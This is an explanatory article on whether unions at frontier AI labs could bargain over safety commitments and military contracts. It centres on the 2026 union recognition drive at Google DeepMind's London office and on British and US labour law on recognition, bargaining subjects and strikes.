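# Should unions at AI labs bargain over safety practices and military use?

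## What would a union at an AI lab do, and why is it proposed?

A trade union, or labor union in American usage, is an organisation that represents workers collectively in dealings with their employer, mostly over pay, hours, holidays and dismissals. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and the best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Some staff at these labs want a union that would also negotiate over what the lab has promised to do about dangerous models, and whether armed forces and intelligence agencies may use its models. Steinhorn reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that some 1,200 employees at DeepMind's London office were expecting a union ballot at the start of December 2026.

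### How a union comes to bargain

Anyone can found a union, but getting an employer to negotiate with it is harder. An employer recognises a union when it accepts, voluntarily or by legal order, that the union negotiates for a group of staff, called the bargaining unit. The negotiation is called collective bargaining. According to the British government's guide *Joining a trade union*, the two sides have to agree who belongs to the unit, which issues they will discuss and how they will handle disagreements. The resulting collective agreement can cover all staff, including those who never joined the union.

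Whoever decides which lab employees belong to the bargaining unit also influences what the union will ask for. A unit made up only of research scientists may want something quite different from one that includes sales staff, lawyers and recruiters.

In Britain, a union must first ask the employer for voluntary recognition. If the employer refuses, and is not a very small firm, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition. The government's companion guide for *Employers* describes both steps. In the US, the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, oversees union elections. Organisers need signatures from at least 30% of the group to ask for a secret ballot, according to the US government's guide *Forming a union at a non-union workplace*, and they win with a majority of the votes cast. If 600 people vote in a unit of 1,000, for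 example, 301 votes are enough to make the union the exclusive bargaining agent for all 1,000. An employer that then refuses to bargain with the union breaks the law. An employer can also recognise a union without an election if the union shows majority support in some other way, usually with signed cards.

A duty to bargain requires an employer to negotiate in good faith, but not to agree to anything. It also does not cover every subject. DeepMind's management argues that it would have to discuss holiday pay and hours, but not which contracts the company takes on.

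### Organising without recognition

In January 2021, staff at Google's parent company, Alphabet, tried a different model. They announced the Alphabet Workers Union, a members-only union (also "minority union"), which represents only the workers who join and pay dues. It admits contractors and temporary workers as well as direct employees, and charges dues of 1% of annual compensation. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* put membership at over a thousand across the United States and Canada, equivalent to less than 1% of the roughly 130,000 direct employees Alphabet had when the union began.

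Alphabet does not recognise the union and does not have to. The labor board has never required an employer to bargain with a group that lacks majority support in a defined bargaining unit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Why Google Workers Are Looking for That ‘Union’ Label*. When the union formed, a Google executive said the company would "continue engaging directly with all our employees", according to Reuters' *Google workers form small union, eyeing more protests over working conditions*. Without bargaining rights, such a union relies on publicity, legal help and paid organisers. In July 2026 the union's members took a 4,500-signature petition for protection against layoffs to the company's headquarters in Mountain View. The union's leaders told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the chief executive did not meet them, but a member of his staff did.

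Small groups inside the union have gone further. In 2023, members who work on Google projects but are paid by the consultancy Accenture voted for a union. According to the Alphabet Workers Union (2026), the labor board found in April 2026 that Google had unlawfully refused to bargain over their working conditions. Google had denied being their employer. The case covers a few dozen writers and trainers, not the researchers who build the main models.

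An informal coalition is looser still. Its members sign a letter, talk to the press or threaten to resign, but they have no dues, officers or legal standing as a union. On paper, American law protects any two or more workers who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they call themselves a union. Coalitions can win, as they did in 2018, when Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several of them resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Eight years later about 600 employees signed a letter against a new deal on classified military work, but Fortune (2026) reported that the leadership did not give way. A company can easily ignore an open letter once it has decided to, and the contrast between the two outcomes largely explains why some of the same people now want union recognition.

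They start from a low base. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's source for employment figures, gives these shares of American employees who belonged to a union in 2025:

| Group | Union members |
|---|---|
| All wage and salary workers | 10.0% |
| Public sector | 32.9% |
| Private sector | 5.9% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 3.7% |
| Architecture and engineering occupations | 6.4% |
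| Life, physical and social science occupations | 10.7% |
| Education, training and library occupations | 32.5% |

About 239,000 of the 6.5 million workers in computing are union members, the same share as in 2024. The gap between computing and the private sector, which includes the labs, is narrower than the gap between computing and all workers, which is the usual comparison. The rows for scientists and teachers show that a long education does not keep people out of unions. Steinhorn attributes the weakness of tech unions partly to high pay and stock options. The figures also slightly overstate union membership, because they come from a household survey that asks people whether they are members of a union "or of an employee association similar to a union" (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Union Members*, 2026), so someone who pays dues to an unrecognised union can answer yes.

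### The promises at issue

A safety commitment is a lab's public promise to test, delay, restrict or stop a model under stated conditions. The main examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the lab lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon or carrying out large cyberattacks, and says how it will test for them. It also names the safeguards it will put in place if a model crosses a given threshold, in some cases before releasing the model and in others before training it further.

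The company writes this document and can rewrite it within the limits of local law. Senior management proposes changes, and at some labs the board has to approve them. Ordinary staff run the tests and build the safeguards but have no vote on the changes.

Labs also make promises about what customers, including the military, may do. On 28 February 2026, OpenAI published part of its contract with the Pentagon, along with three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions of the "social credit" kind. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said that it keeps "full discretion" over the safety systems it runs around the model. That discretion lets OpenAI resist a customer who wants weaker filters, but also lets it weaken them itself, as it accused other labs of doing for national-security customers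 in the same announcement. Two days later, the company and the department agreed between themselves to add new wording on surveillance.

Staff object most to the phrase "any lawful purpose", or "any lawful use". It comes from a memo of 9 January 2026 in which the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. According to Lawfare, a legal-analysis site, this means a supplier has to drop any restriction that goes beyond what the law requires, whether it is written into the contract or built into the model. For example, if a lab's own policy forbids using its model to choose targets,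 that ban would survive an unqualified "any lawful use" contract only where a law or regulation imposes the same ban.

So the strength of the limit depends on the law behind it. In the contract wording that OpenAI published, this clause bars the model from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where a statute, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that existing rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes, and that the department can change many of those rules whenever it likes. OpenAI answers that its contract fixes the rules as they stand today, and that it also has technical protection because the model runs only in the cloud, under filters that OpenAI controls. The published wording supports the first answer only partly at best, because it specifies a version date for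 one weapons directive but for none of the other department policies it invokes. The technical protection may well be stronger, but it depends on the discretion that OpenAI kept.

Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose" in classified work, joining OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Anthropic had refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the administration labeled it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of federal contracting, as Toh and Mullins recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026).

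### Three different demands

People who want "a say" over all this may mean any of three things, and campaigns tend to ask for them in one breath.

A right to refuse work lets an employee stay out of certain projects without limiting what the company can sell. When an individual holds this right under their employment contract, it is called a conscience clause, and it lets them decline certain work on moral grounds without punishment. DeepMind's organisers want something like this for technology that would let armies automate killing or let governments spy on people indiscriminately. It is hard to define which work the right should cover, because a lab sells roughly the same general model to everyone. Under Hegseth's memo, the military should get the newest models within 30 days of their public release, so an engineer who never works on a defence project may still be improving a model the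 Pentagon will soon use.

A right to be informed and consulted gives staff information before a decision and a chance to argue about it, but management still decides. British employers must already give a recognised union certain information for bargaining, such as the pay structure or the company's profits, assets and liabilities, according to the government guide *Working with trade unions*. Staff who care about safety would want other information, such as test results, planned changes to a safety commitment, or the terms of a military contract. Some of that is secret by law. The full details of Google's Pentagon deal are classified, so the right would have to exclude them or let only a few people with security clearance see them. But staff cannot refuse work because of its purpose unless they know what that purpose is.

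A veto would let staff stop the company from making a sale or release. The Communication Workers Union, one of two unions that DeepMind staff asked their employer to recognise in May 2026, said they were "seeking an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military", according to Alliance News's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). That demand concerns what the whole company sells. Fortune (2026) reports that 98% backed the bid for recognition in a vote of the union's members at DeepMind, all of whom had chosen to join. A staff veto would be limited to powers the company holds. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* relays a report that the contract gives Google no veto over how the government uses the technology. If so, employees with a veto could block the signing or renewal of such a deal, but not a particular use of the model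 while the deal was in force.

When many employees refuse to work on a project together, their refusal can have much the same effect as a veto, because a lab can replace one engineer but may have to end the project if two hundred specialists decline. Staff could also hold a research strike, in which they stop the work that improves the lab's main models but carry on with their other duties. That would put pressure on the company without giving anyone formal power over its sales.

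### The case and the objections

The case for bargaining is that management can now change a lab's promises on its own, and that researchers who are hard to replace have the leverage to turn those promises into a binding agreement.

Critics make four objections. First, staff who own or expect to receive shares may want to go faster than their managers do. A commenter suggested this under *Unions for AI safety?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that argued for such a union. Second, nobody elected AI researchers to make defence policy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made a similar objection to Anthropic when he said that a single private company could not control the rules of the US military. Third, unions look after their members first, and may fight harder for jobs and conditions inside the lab than against dangers to everyone outside it. Fourth, organising could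 leave the more careful labs with fewer staff who worry about safety, if managers there come to believe that such people slow the company down and stop hiring them.

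## What do Google DeepMind's staff want, and how far have they got?

Google DeepMind will be the first frontier lab with a recognised union if the campaign in its London office succeeds. Two unions asked the company for recognition in May 2026, and it refused. After months of unsuccessful talks, they applied in November to the Central Arbitration Committee for a legal order. By early December, the staff as a whole had still not voted.

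### How the campaign began

The two unions are the Communication Workers Union (CWU), best known for representing postal and telecoms staff, and Unite, one of the largest unions in Britain. They had already campaigned together at Google's British offices over more ordinary workplace issues. In Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*, their joint committee cited the mass layoffs of 2023, constant reorganisation, and concerns about pay and disciplinary procedures. Employees who signed Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* backed bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and the petition did not mention military customers. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) shows that the two unions also made an application over Google UK, but in May 2026 a DeepMind spokesperson said that neither Google UK nor Google DeepMind had a recognised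 union.

The DeepMind campaign started in February 2025, when Alphabet dropped its pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED. Two organisers told Steinhorn that much of the impetus came from the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. One of them had joined out of concern that AI helps authoritarian governments in general, and counted the United States as one.

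Google's main Israeli contract is Project Nimbus, under which it and Amazon supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI tools. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the customers include Israel's military and its leading weapons manufacturers. According to an employee quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, DeepMind's leaders have repeatedly told staff that Israel uses their work only for administrative purposes. The employee replied that even administrative help makes killing "cheaper, faster and more efficient". A promise to keep Google's models away from weapons would therefore not satisfy this employee, who objects to the customer as well as the use.

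The organisers partly modelled themselves on Serbia's "faceless" student movement, which avoided having a leader. They speak to reporters anonymously, which protects them from the backlash at work that some of them fear, but makes it hard for outsiders to know whether a quotation reflects the views of twenty people or several hundred.

### The Pentagon agreement and the staff letter

In the last days of April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense run its Gemini models on classified military networks for "any lawful purpose", according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The phrase is close to the one in Hegseth's January memo. Critics told Fortune, which published the article, that the deal could open the way to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, with few enforceable limits. Only people with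 security clearance can see what the military asks a model to do on a classified network, so most of the engineers who build Gemini would have no way to check.

Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) reported that seven AI companies had agreements with the Pentagon for "lawful use". Nolan named Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic was the exception. If Google pulled out, the Pentagon could turn to at least five other companies on similar terms, including two that train their own frontier models.

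More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal in April. They came from Google as a whole, so the number is a poor guide to opinion in DeepMind's London office. It is also far smaller than the thousands who signed the 2018 petition against Project Maven, a contract Google then gave up. Current and former employees told Fortune that cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs across the industry had weakened their position since then. A few people went further than signing. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, stopped work the day after Google announced the deal and resigned in October.

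Google defended the agreement in an April statement to the New York Times, which Bot Mutiny reprints. Spokeswoman Jenn Crider said Google was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI labs and technology companies working "in support of national security". She added that Google still held to a consensus among companies and governments against using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight".

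Crider's statement is narrower than it sounds. She described a consensus to which Google is committed, but did not say that the contract binds the Pentagon to it. The statement's last four words leave room for autonomous weapons with "appropriate" human oversight, which she did not define, and on one reading they qualify the surveillance limit too. The word "domestic" means that the surveillance limit does not protect people outside the United States, whom the London organisers mostly talk about. If the contract also denies Google a veto over particular uses, as Engadget reported, the company could sincerely hold to all of this and still have no way to enforce it.

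### The 98% vote

On 5 May 2026 the CWU published a letter asking DeepMind's management to recognise it and Unite. Only DeepMind employees who already belonged to the CWU, through its branch for technology workers, United Tech and Allied Workers, could vote on whether to ask for recognition, and 98% of those who voted were in favour. Several headlines wrongly said that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise. There had been no vote among DeepMind's employees generally, as Nolan reported and the company said in its first public reply: "At this stage in the process, there has been no vote to unionize."

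Union members can be expected to want their union recognised, so the percentage is weak evidence of what other staff want. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) dates the vote to early May and refers to "unprecedented numbers" of DeepMind employees joining, but the union did not publish the number of voters. A result of 98% could mean 49 people out of 50 or 490 out of 500. In an office of about a thousand, 49 people would be a small group of activists, while 490 would be close to half the workforce.

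The letter gave management ten working days to recognise the unions voluntarily or take another step, such as agreeing to mediated negotiations. Otherwise, the unions would start the legal process for compulsory recognition. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, wrote in the letter that he hoped "recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary". DeepMind's spokesperson called the request standard process and said the company had "always valued constructive dialogue with employees".

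### Refusal and talks

Google's reply is dated 19 May, the tenth working day after the unions published their letter. The company refused voluntary recognition but offered to keep talking through Acas, a state-funded service that helps employers and unions reach agreements but cannot impose them. In its press release, the CWU welcomed the offer, called the coming talks "an historic first", and mentioned the refusal in half a sentence.

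The offer also delayed the point at which the unions could seek a legal order, because under the British rules it opened a negotiation period of 20 working days, which the two sides could agree to extend (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). Without an extension, the period would have ended around the middle of June. The unions did not apply for an order until 12 November, nearly six months after the refusal.

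A DeepMind spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the company had declined to recognise the unions "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Those are the three subjects that British law treats as the core of compulsory bargaining. The unions had spent the previous fortnight talking about Gaza, Iran and the Pentagon, but Google carefully left the military contracts out of its description of their request.

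Employees, union officials and company representatives then held a series of meetings. The organisers came away believing Google was not taking them seriously. "Management has refused to come to the table," Chadfield told WIRED. He complained that the company had passed the matter to its human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google's spokesman Tom Hewett said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had kept up "open and transparent communication" with employees and the unions.

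Both accounts may be accurate. Google did send human resources staff to the meetings. They usually handle matters such as holiday pay, and are unlikely to have any authority over the Department of Defense contract that the organisers wanted to discuss.

Nolan (2026), in *Behind the exit of DeepMind’s CEO*, reported on 10 August that DeepMind's chief executive had left during the summer amid low morale, delayed models and the loss of many skilled staff. An employer that is already losing people has more reason to avoid a fight with those who remain. Employees told Steinhorn that management had been "timid" about opposing the union, that the human resources team worried about attrition, and that DeepMind had made no layoffs in years. These are union supporters' impressions, but the reported departures make them easier to believe.

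In early November, Google opened its British offices, including King's Cross in London, to recruiters from another union, Prospect, which represents professional and technical staff. It did so after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). Access lets a union talk to employees on the premises but does not oblige the company to negotiate with it. Prospect is not a party to the DeepMind application.

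### Where the case stands

The CWU and Unite applied jointly to the Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November 2026. They asked it to confirm that they have enough support among the workers to trigger a ballot, whose result the company would have to respect. The same day, the organisers emailed all of DeepMind's British staff, saying that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". They told colleagues to expect the ballot in the coming months and urged them to vote.

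The Central Arbitration Committee first decides whether an application can proceed, as its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) explains. It accepted most of the applications it considered in the year to March 2026 and in earlier years. The employer and the unions then try to agree on the bargaining unit, if they have not already done so, and the committee decides it if they cannot. A ballot can go ahead only after the bargaining unit is settled.

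By the start of December there was no public sign that the committee had accepted the DeepMind application, and no date for a ballot. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that staff would vote "soon". If Google disputes the bargaining unit, the process could take much longer.

There is something to dispute, because the published figures for the unit do not agree:

| Source | Number of staff | Who they are |
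|---|---|---|
| Nolan, May | Around 1,000 | Staff tied to the London office |
| Computer Weekly, May | At least 1,000 | Staff tied to the London office |
| Communication Workers Union, May | Over 1,000 | Workers at the London offices |
| Bot Mutiny, November | Roughly 1,000 | Staff in product-focused roles |
| Steinhorn, December | 1,200 | Employees in London |

The easiest explanation is that 1,200 is the whole office and 1,000 either an older count or a part of it. The description matters more than the number. If the unit takes in only "product-focused" roles, as WIRED's report on the application has it, some of DeepMind's research scientists may be outside it. The organisers' claim to leverage rests on staff whom Google would struggle to replace, and Steinhorn's sources had the researchers in mind. A union that could not negotiate for them would lose part of that leverage, although they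 could still join it as individuals. (Bot Mutiny writes that the 1,000 would "qualify for union membership" if the application succeeds. In fact they can join now. What they would gain is a union that negotiates for them.)

According to Steinhorn, the union wins if more people vote yes than no. The organisers hope that more than half of the 1,200 staff will vote, and that most of those will vote yes. If 601 people voted, 301 yes votes would be enough, or about a quarter of the office. That result would settle who negotiates with Google, but it would be only weak evidence that DeepMind's staff want the company out of military work, since some of the 301 might have voted yes because of pay or job security.

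Very little is known about employees who oppose the union. The best evidence that they exist and have spoken to management is Hewett's statement in November that Google had "consistently listened to both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". He did not say how many opponents there were or what they objected to, and Google has an interest in mentioning them. No group of staff has campaigned publicly against recognition. Some opponents may dislike unions in general, while others may support the military contracts, or share the organisers' worries but doubt that a union is the right way to address them. Management argued at one stage that unions are undemocratic, but the organisers told Steinhorn that this had failed to persuade staff. The ballot would give the first real count of how many employees support the union and how many oppose it.

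### What the staff are asking for

The union published four demands in May. They differ a good deal in how much control they would give staff over the company:

| Demand | Kind | What Google would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| End the use of Google AI by Israel and the US military | Veto over sales | Leave existing contracts and sign no new ones |
| Restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance | Limit on company policy | Stop developing certain products for any customer |
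| Create an independent ethics oversight body | Consultation or veto, depending on its powers | Submit projects to outside review |
| Let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds | Conscience clause | Give objectors other work without punishing them |

The first demand goes furthest because it would exclude certain customers whatever they used the models for. An army payroll department would lose access along with a targeting unit. According to Bot Mutiny, staff still intended in November to demand that Google back out of its agreements with both militaries. DeepMind's local managers may not have the power to grant this, because the contracts are Google's and the proposed bargaining unit covers only DeepMind's London office. One researcher seemed to have this problem in mind when telling Nolan that staff might seek a place in the company's ethics and deployment reviews, "or even on the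 Alphabet board".

Many Google staff wanted in 2018 to keep their work out of Project Maven. They succeeded when Google left the project in 2019, but the programme carried on without it. Computer Weekly notes reports that the US has since used Maven to choose targets in the war with Iran.

The second demand would restore Google's promise, published after the Maven protests, not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It restricts what the company builds and would apply to every customer, so its scope is broader than the first demand's in that respect. But it is much weaker in another, because the Pentagon and the Israeli government could keep using Gemini for logistics, translation or office work. A lab could consistently accept the second demand and reject the first. Google could keep most of its government business by doing so, though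 hardly under a contract that allows "any lawful purpose".

The unions have not said publicly who would appoint the ethics body's members, whether it could see classified contracts, or whether Google would have to follow its advice. How much the body would matter depends on these details. Management would still make the decisions if the body only reviewed projects and published its opinions. If Google needed the body's approval before signing a contract, outsiders rather than staff would hold a veto. The researcher who wanted a seat in the company's own reviews was asking for something different, since a staff member would not be independent of Google.

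The right to refuse work is the most modest of the four demands, since Google could grant it and keep all its contracts. The organisers told Steinhorn that they want it written into a collective agreement. But management argues that it need only discuss holiday pay and hours, which would rule out all four demands.

The May list does not include protection against layoffs, although the earlier campaign at Google UK put the layoffs of 2023 first among its reasons. DeepMind employees also told Steinhorn that they should organise now, because they may lose leverage once companies start to claim that automation can replace researchers too. Job security could plausibly become a higher priority once negotiations begin, since it affects everyone in the unit, while fewer people are likely to have a strong view on Project Nimbus.

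Staff have talked about using in-person protests and research strikes to press these demands. The CWU described both to Nolan as part of a wider campaign against Google's military contracts. Computer Weekly reported only that DeepMind staff around the world were considering them. Liguori, who took part in the union drive before she resigned, told Steinhorn that the labs "cannot afford strikes" but added that she was not claiming a strike was close.

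None of the four demands deals with DeepMind's safety commitments. The organisers have not publicly asked for a say in when the lab tests a model for dangerous abilities, what result should delay a release, or who may rewrite the Frontier Safety Framework. Their November email refers to how AI is "developed and deployed", which could cover all of these questions, and an ethics body might take them up. But the campaign is about armies and surveillance, so it offers direct evidence only about bargaining over military use.

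The London group hopes that employees in the British offices of OpenAI and Anthropic will copy its methods, though staff elsewhere might organise over different issues. One member told Steinhorn that people in the United States seem to worry more about AI threatening humanity's survival than about military contracts, and that this concern could start its own union movement. The member also said that some Anthropic employees were becoming more open to organising, partly because they worried that the company's governance could concentrate power.

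## Can a lab be made to bargain over safety and military contracts?

Neither British nor American law requires a lab to bargain over its safety commitments or its choice of customers. British law compels an unwilling employer to negotiate only on pay, hours and holidays. American law requires bargaining on more subjects, probably including which tasks staff have to do, but not on most decisions about what a company makes and whom it sells to. Striking over those decisions is legally risky in both countries.

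### How British law compels an employer to bargain

The rules are in a schedule to the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. A union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee if the employer refuses or ignores its written request for recognition, or if talks over the request fail. The committee checks that the employer has at least 21 workers, that the union is independent of the employer, and that no other union already negotiates for the same people. At least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit must belong to the union.

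When the committee settles a dispute over the bargaining unit, it mainly considers whether the unit is compatible with effective management. It can order recognition without a ballot if most workers in the unit already belong to the union; otherwise, the workers vote.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made these tests easier from 6 April 2026. According to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, a union no longer has to show at the outset that most of the unit would probably support it, and it wins the ballot with a simple majority of the votes cast. Ministers can also lower the 10% membership test to as little as 2%, but the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that 10% still applies until they make new regulations. In a unit of 1,200 people, the largest published figure for DeepMind's London office, the change looks like this:

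| Test | Before 6 April 2026 | Since 6 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Union members needed to apply | 120 | 120 |
| Likely supporters the union must show when it applies | 601 | None |
| Yes votes needed if 601 people vote | 480 | 301 |

The old figure of 480 comes from a rule that yes votes had to equal at least 40% of the whole unit, including non-voters. The DeepMind unions applied in November, so they need only a simple majority.

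After a union wins, the two sides have 30 working days to agree on how they will negotiate. If they fail, the committee can eventually impose a procedure. The standard procedure, which ministers published in 2000, sets up a joint negotiating body and a series of meetings with deadlines. The employer has to attend, consider the union's claim and reply to it. A court can order an employer that stays away to follow the procedure, but cannot order it to accept the claim.

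The schedule defines collective bargaining as negotiation over pay, hours and holidays, and a later amendment excluded pensions from "pay". Parliament created the procedure in 1999 as a fallback for unions whose employers would not deal with them at all, and it required those employers to bargain over only these few subjects. The two sides can agree to add any others. DeepMind's management is therefore right that a union victory would not oblige it to discuss military contracts.

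### When British staff can strike

A British union can call a strike without being recognised, but it needs a "trade dispute". Calling a strike usually involves inducing staff to break their employment contracts. Inducing them to do so is a civil wrong, so the employer can ask a court for damages and for an injunction ordering the union to call off the strike. The 1992 Act protects the union from such claims if it is pursuing a trade dispute and has followed the rules on ballots and notice.

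The dispute must be between workers and their own employer, and it must relate "wholly or mainly" to subjects listed in the Act. These include terms and conditions of employment, the duties of a job, and the way an employer allocates work. The list covers much more than pay, hours and holidays, so a union can lawfully strike over some subjects that the employer has no duty to discuss.

In 1977, the Court of Appeal considered a political objection to a work task. The BBC was about to broadcast the FA Cup football final via a satellite over the Indian Ocean, which would let viewers in South Africa watch it. The union at the BBC opposed apartheid, and its members threatened not to transmit the signal, according to a summary of *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*. The court granted the BBC an injunction. It found no trade dispute, because the union wanted to keep the match off South African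 screens and had not asked for any change to its members' terms and conditions.

Lord Denning, who presided, thought "terms and conditions" could include practices that both sides accept without writing them into a contract. He said the union might have stayed within the law by asking the BBC for a term under which its members did not have to take part in broadcasts to South Africa. If the BBC had refused, that might have been a trade dispute, because the technicians would have been making a demand about their own jobs, even though their moral objection was the same.

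However, in *Universe Tankships*, a 1982 shipping case, Lord Cross warned that a union could not turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute by insisting that the employer write the demand into employment contracts. Parliament tightened the law the same year by introducing the "wholly or mainly" test. Until then, a dispute had only to be "connected with" the listed subjects.

The Post Office Engineering Union, a forerunner of the Communication Workers Union, failed the new test in 1983. It had told its members not to connect Mercury, a new private telephone company, to British Telecom's network because, it said, jobs were at stake. In *Mercury Communications v Scott-Garner*, the Court of Appeal concluded that the union was mainly fighting the government's policy of opening the industry to competition, a policy the union had campaigned against for some time.

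A more recent case, *P v NASUWT* (2003), is better for lab staff. Teachers refused to teach a disruptive pupil whom their school had taken back. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that they had a trade dispute because whether they had to teach him was a question about their jobs. An engineer who refuses to adapt a model for a weapons system could make much the same argument.

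These cases show why the wording of the DeepMind unions' demands matters so much. The demand "Our members will not have to work on military projects" concerns the duties of staff. A strike for "Google will not sell to the military" would probably fall outside the Act, because that demand concerns company policy. The second demand is weaker still if a British subsidiary employs the staff while the American parent signs the contracts, because the dispute has to be with the employer. Google's lawyers could also quote the organisers' public statements about Gaza and the Pentagon as evidence of what a strike was mainly about.

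### What American employers must discuss

An American employer must bargain in good faith with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these "mandatory" subjects, and the employer may not change them on its own until negotiations reach deadlock. Any other lawful subject is "permissive", meaning either side can raise it and the other can refuse to discuss it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Borg-Warner* (1958) that neither side may hold up a contract by insisting on a permissive subject.

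Two later Supreme Court rulings deal with business decisions. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer dismissed its maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same plant. The court held that it should have bargained first. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home after a dispute over its fee and dismissed the 35 or so employees who worked there. The court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on those workers, such as severance pay, but not over the decision to end the contract. An employer has to bargain over decisions of this kind only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

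*First National Maintenance* weighs against requiring a lab to bargain over Pentagon contracts, because that case also concerned a decision about whether to keep a customer. Thirty-five people lost their jobs as a direct result, and the court still left the decision to management. A military contract usually puts nobody at the lab out of work, so its link to employment is weaker.

Safety commitments raise a similar problem. Workplace safety is a mandatory subject of bargaining, but it means the safety of the people who work there. A union could insist on discussing how lab staff handle dangerous biological samples, but not whether to delay a model that might help a stranger make a weapon, since that is a decision about a product.

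American unions bargain over AI when employers use it on their own staff. Kyriakoudes (2024) argues that replacing unionised workers with AI resembles the subcontracting in *Fibreboard* and should therefore be a mandatory subject of bargaining. Poynter reports that a striking union at the news organisation ProPublica filed a charge with the labor board over an AI policy that the union said left out job protections and bargaining. Both examples concern AI's effects on union members, so they give little support to a claim to bargain over how a lab's AI affects other people.

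### Who can join, and what the law protects

American law gives supervisors no right to bargain. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgment to exercise any of a dozen kinds of authority over other employees, such as hiring, dismissing, disciplining or assigning them. A job title doesn't determine whether someone is a supervisor. A research lead who suggests experiments to colleagues may well count as an ordinary employee, but one who decides which engineer works on which project may be a supervisor.

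The courts also exclude managers, meaning people who make the employer's policy or use real discretion in carrying it out. In 1980 the Supreme Court put the professors at Yeshiva University in this group because they effectively controlled courses, grading and admissions. The ruling poses a risk for safety campaigners, because a lab that gave its researchers a real vote on when to release models could later argue that they had become managers and lost their right to a union. Britain has no equivalent exclusion, so team leaders at DeepMind can be part of the bargaining unit.

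The law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even without a union. In *Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court applied this protection to seven machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop. A protest must have some link to the protesters' interests as employees. In 2023, the Board broadened the scope of protected "concerted activities", according to OnLabor's *September 1, 2023* (2023). Another ruling that year confirmed that the law covers advocacy for people who are not employees, according to Perkins Coie's *Labor Law Today* (2024).

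A protest against a military contract may or may not have that link to working conditions. In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, several groups of tech workers declared that they would "not stand for our labor being used for mass surveillance, or for war" and urged Congress to ban AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. An employee who repeated the first statement to a manager could say it was about working conditions. A campaign for the ban looks more like ordinary politics, which the labour statute protects much less reliably.

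Legal protection also depends on the method of protest. American law generally does not protect partial strikes, in which employees stay at work but refuse some of their tasks. The research strike that DeepMind staff have discussed closely fits that description, so an American lab could probably discipline or dismiss people who took part in one. In Britain, the same refusal could be lawful industrial action if there was a trade dispute and a proper ballot, though the employer could withhold pay.

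Staff who walk out completely are protected from dismissal, but the employer can fill their jobs. In *Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court said that a company may permanently replace employees who strike over economic demands. Replaced strikers do not get their old jobs back when the strike ends, although they have a claim to later vacancies. Employees who strike because the employer broke labour law can normally return. The legal blog OnLabor explains that *Mackay* also barred employers from discriminating when they take strikers back, for instance by rejecting only the most active organisers. British staff are safer, since dismissal for taking part in a lawful official strike is automatically unfair.

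Frontier labs might not need people to replace strikers. The same OnLabor article found no ruling that squarely decides whether an employer may permanently automate strikers' work. Labs are well placed to try this because they build coding and research agents. In another piece, OnLabor argued that using AI to retaliate against strikers would breach an international convention on the right to organise. The United States has not ratified that convention, so the argument would carry little weight in an American court.

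### The labor board in late 2026

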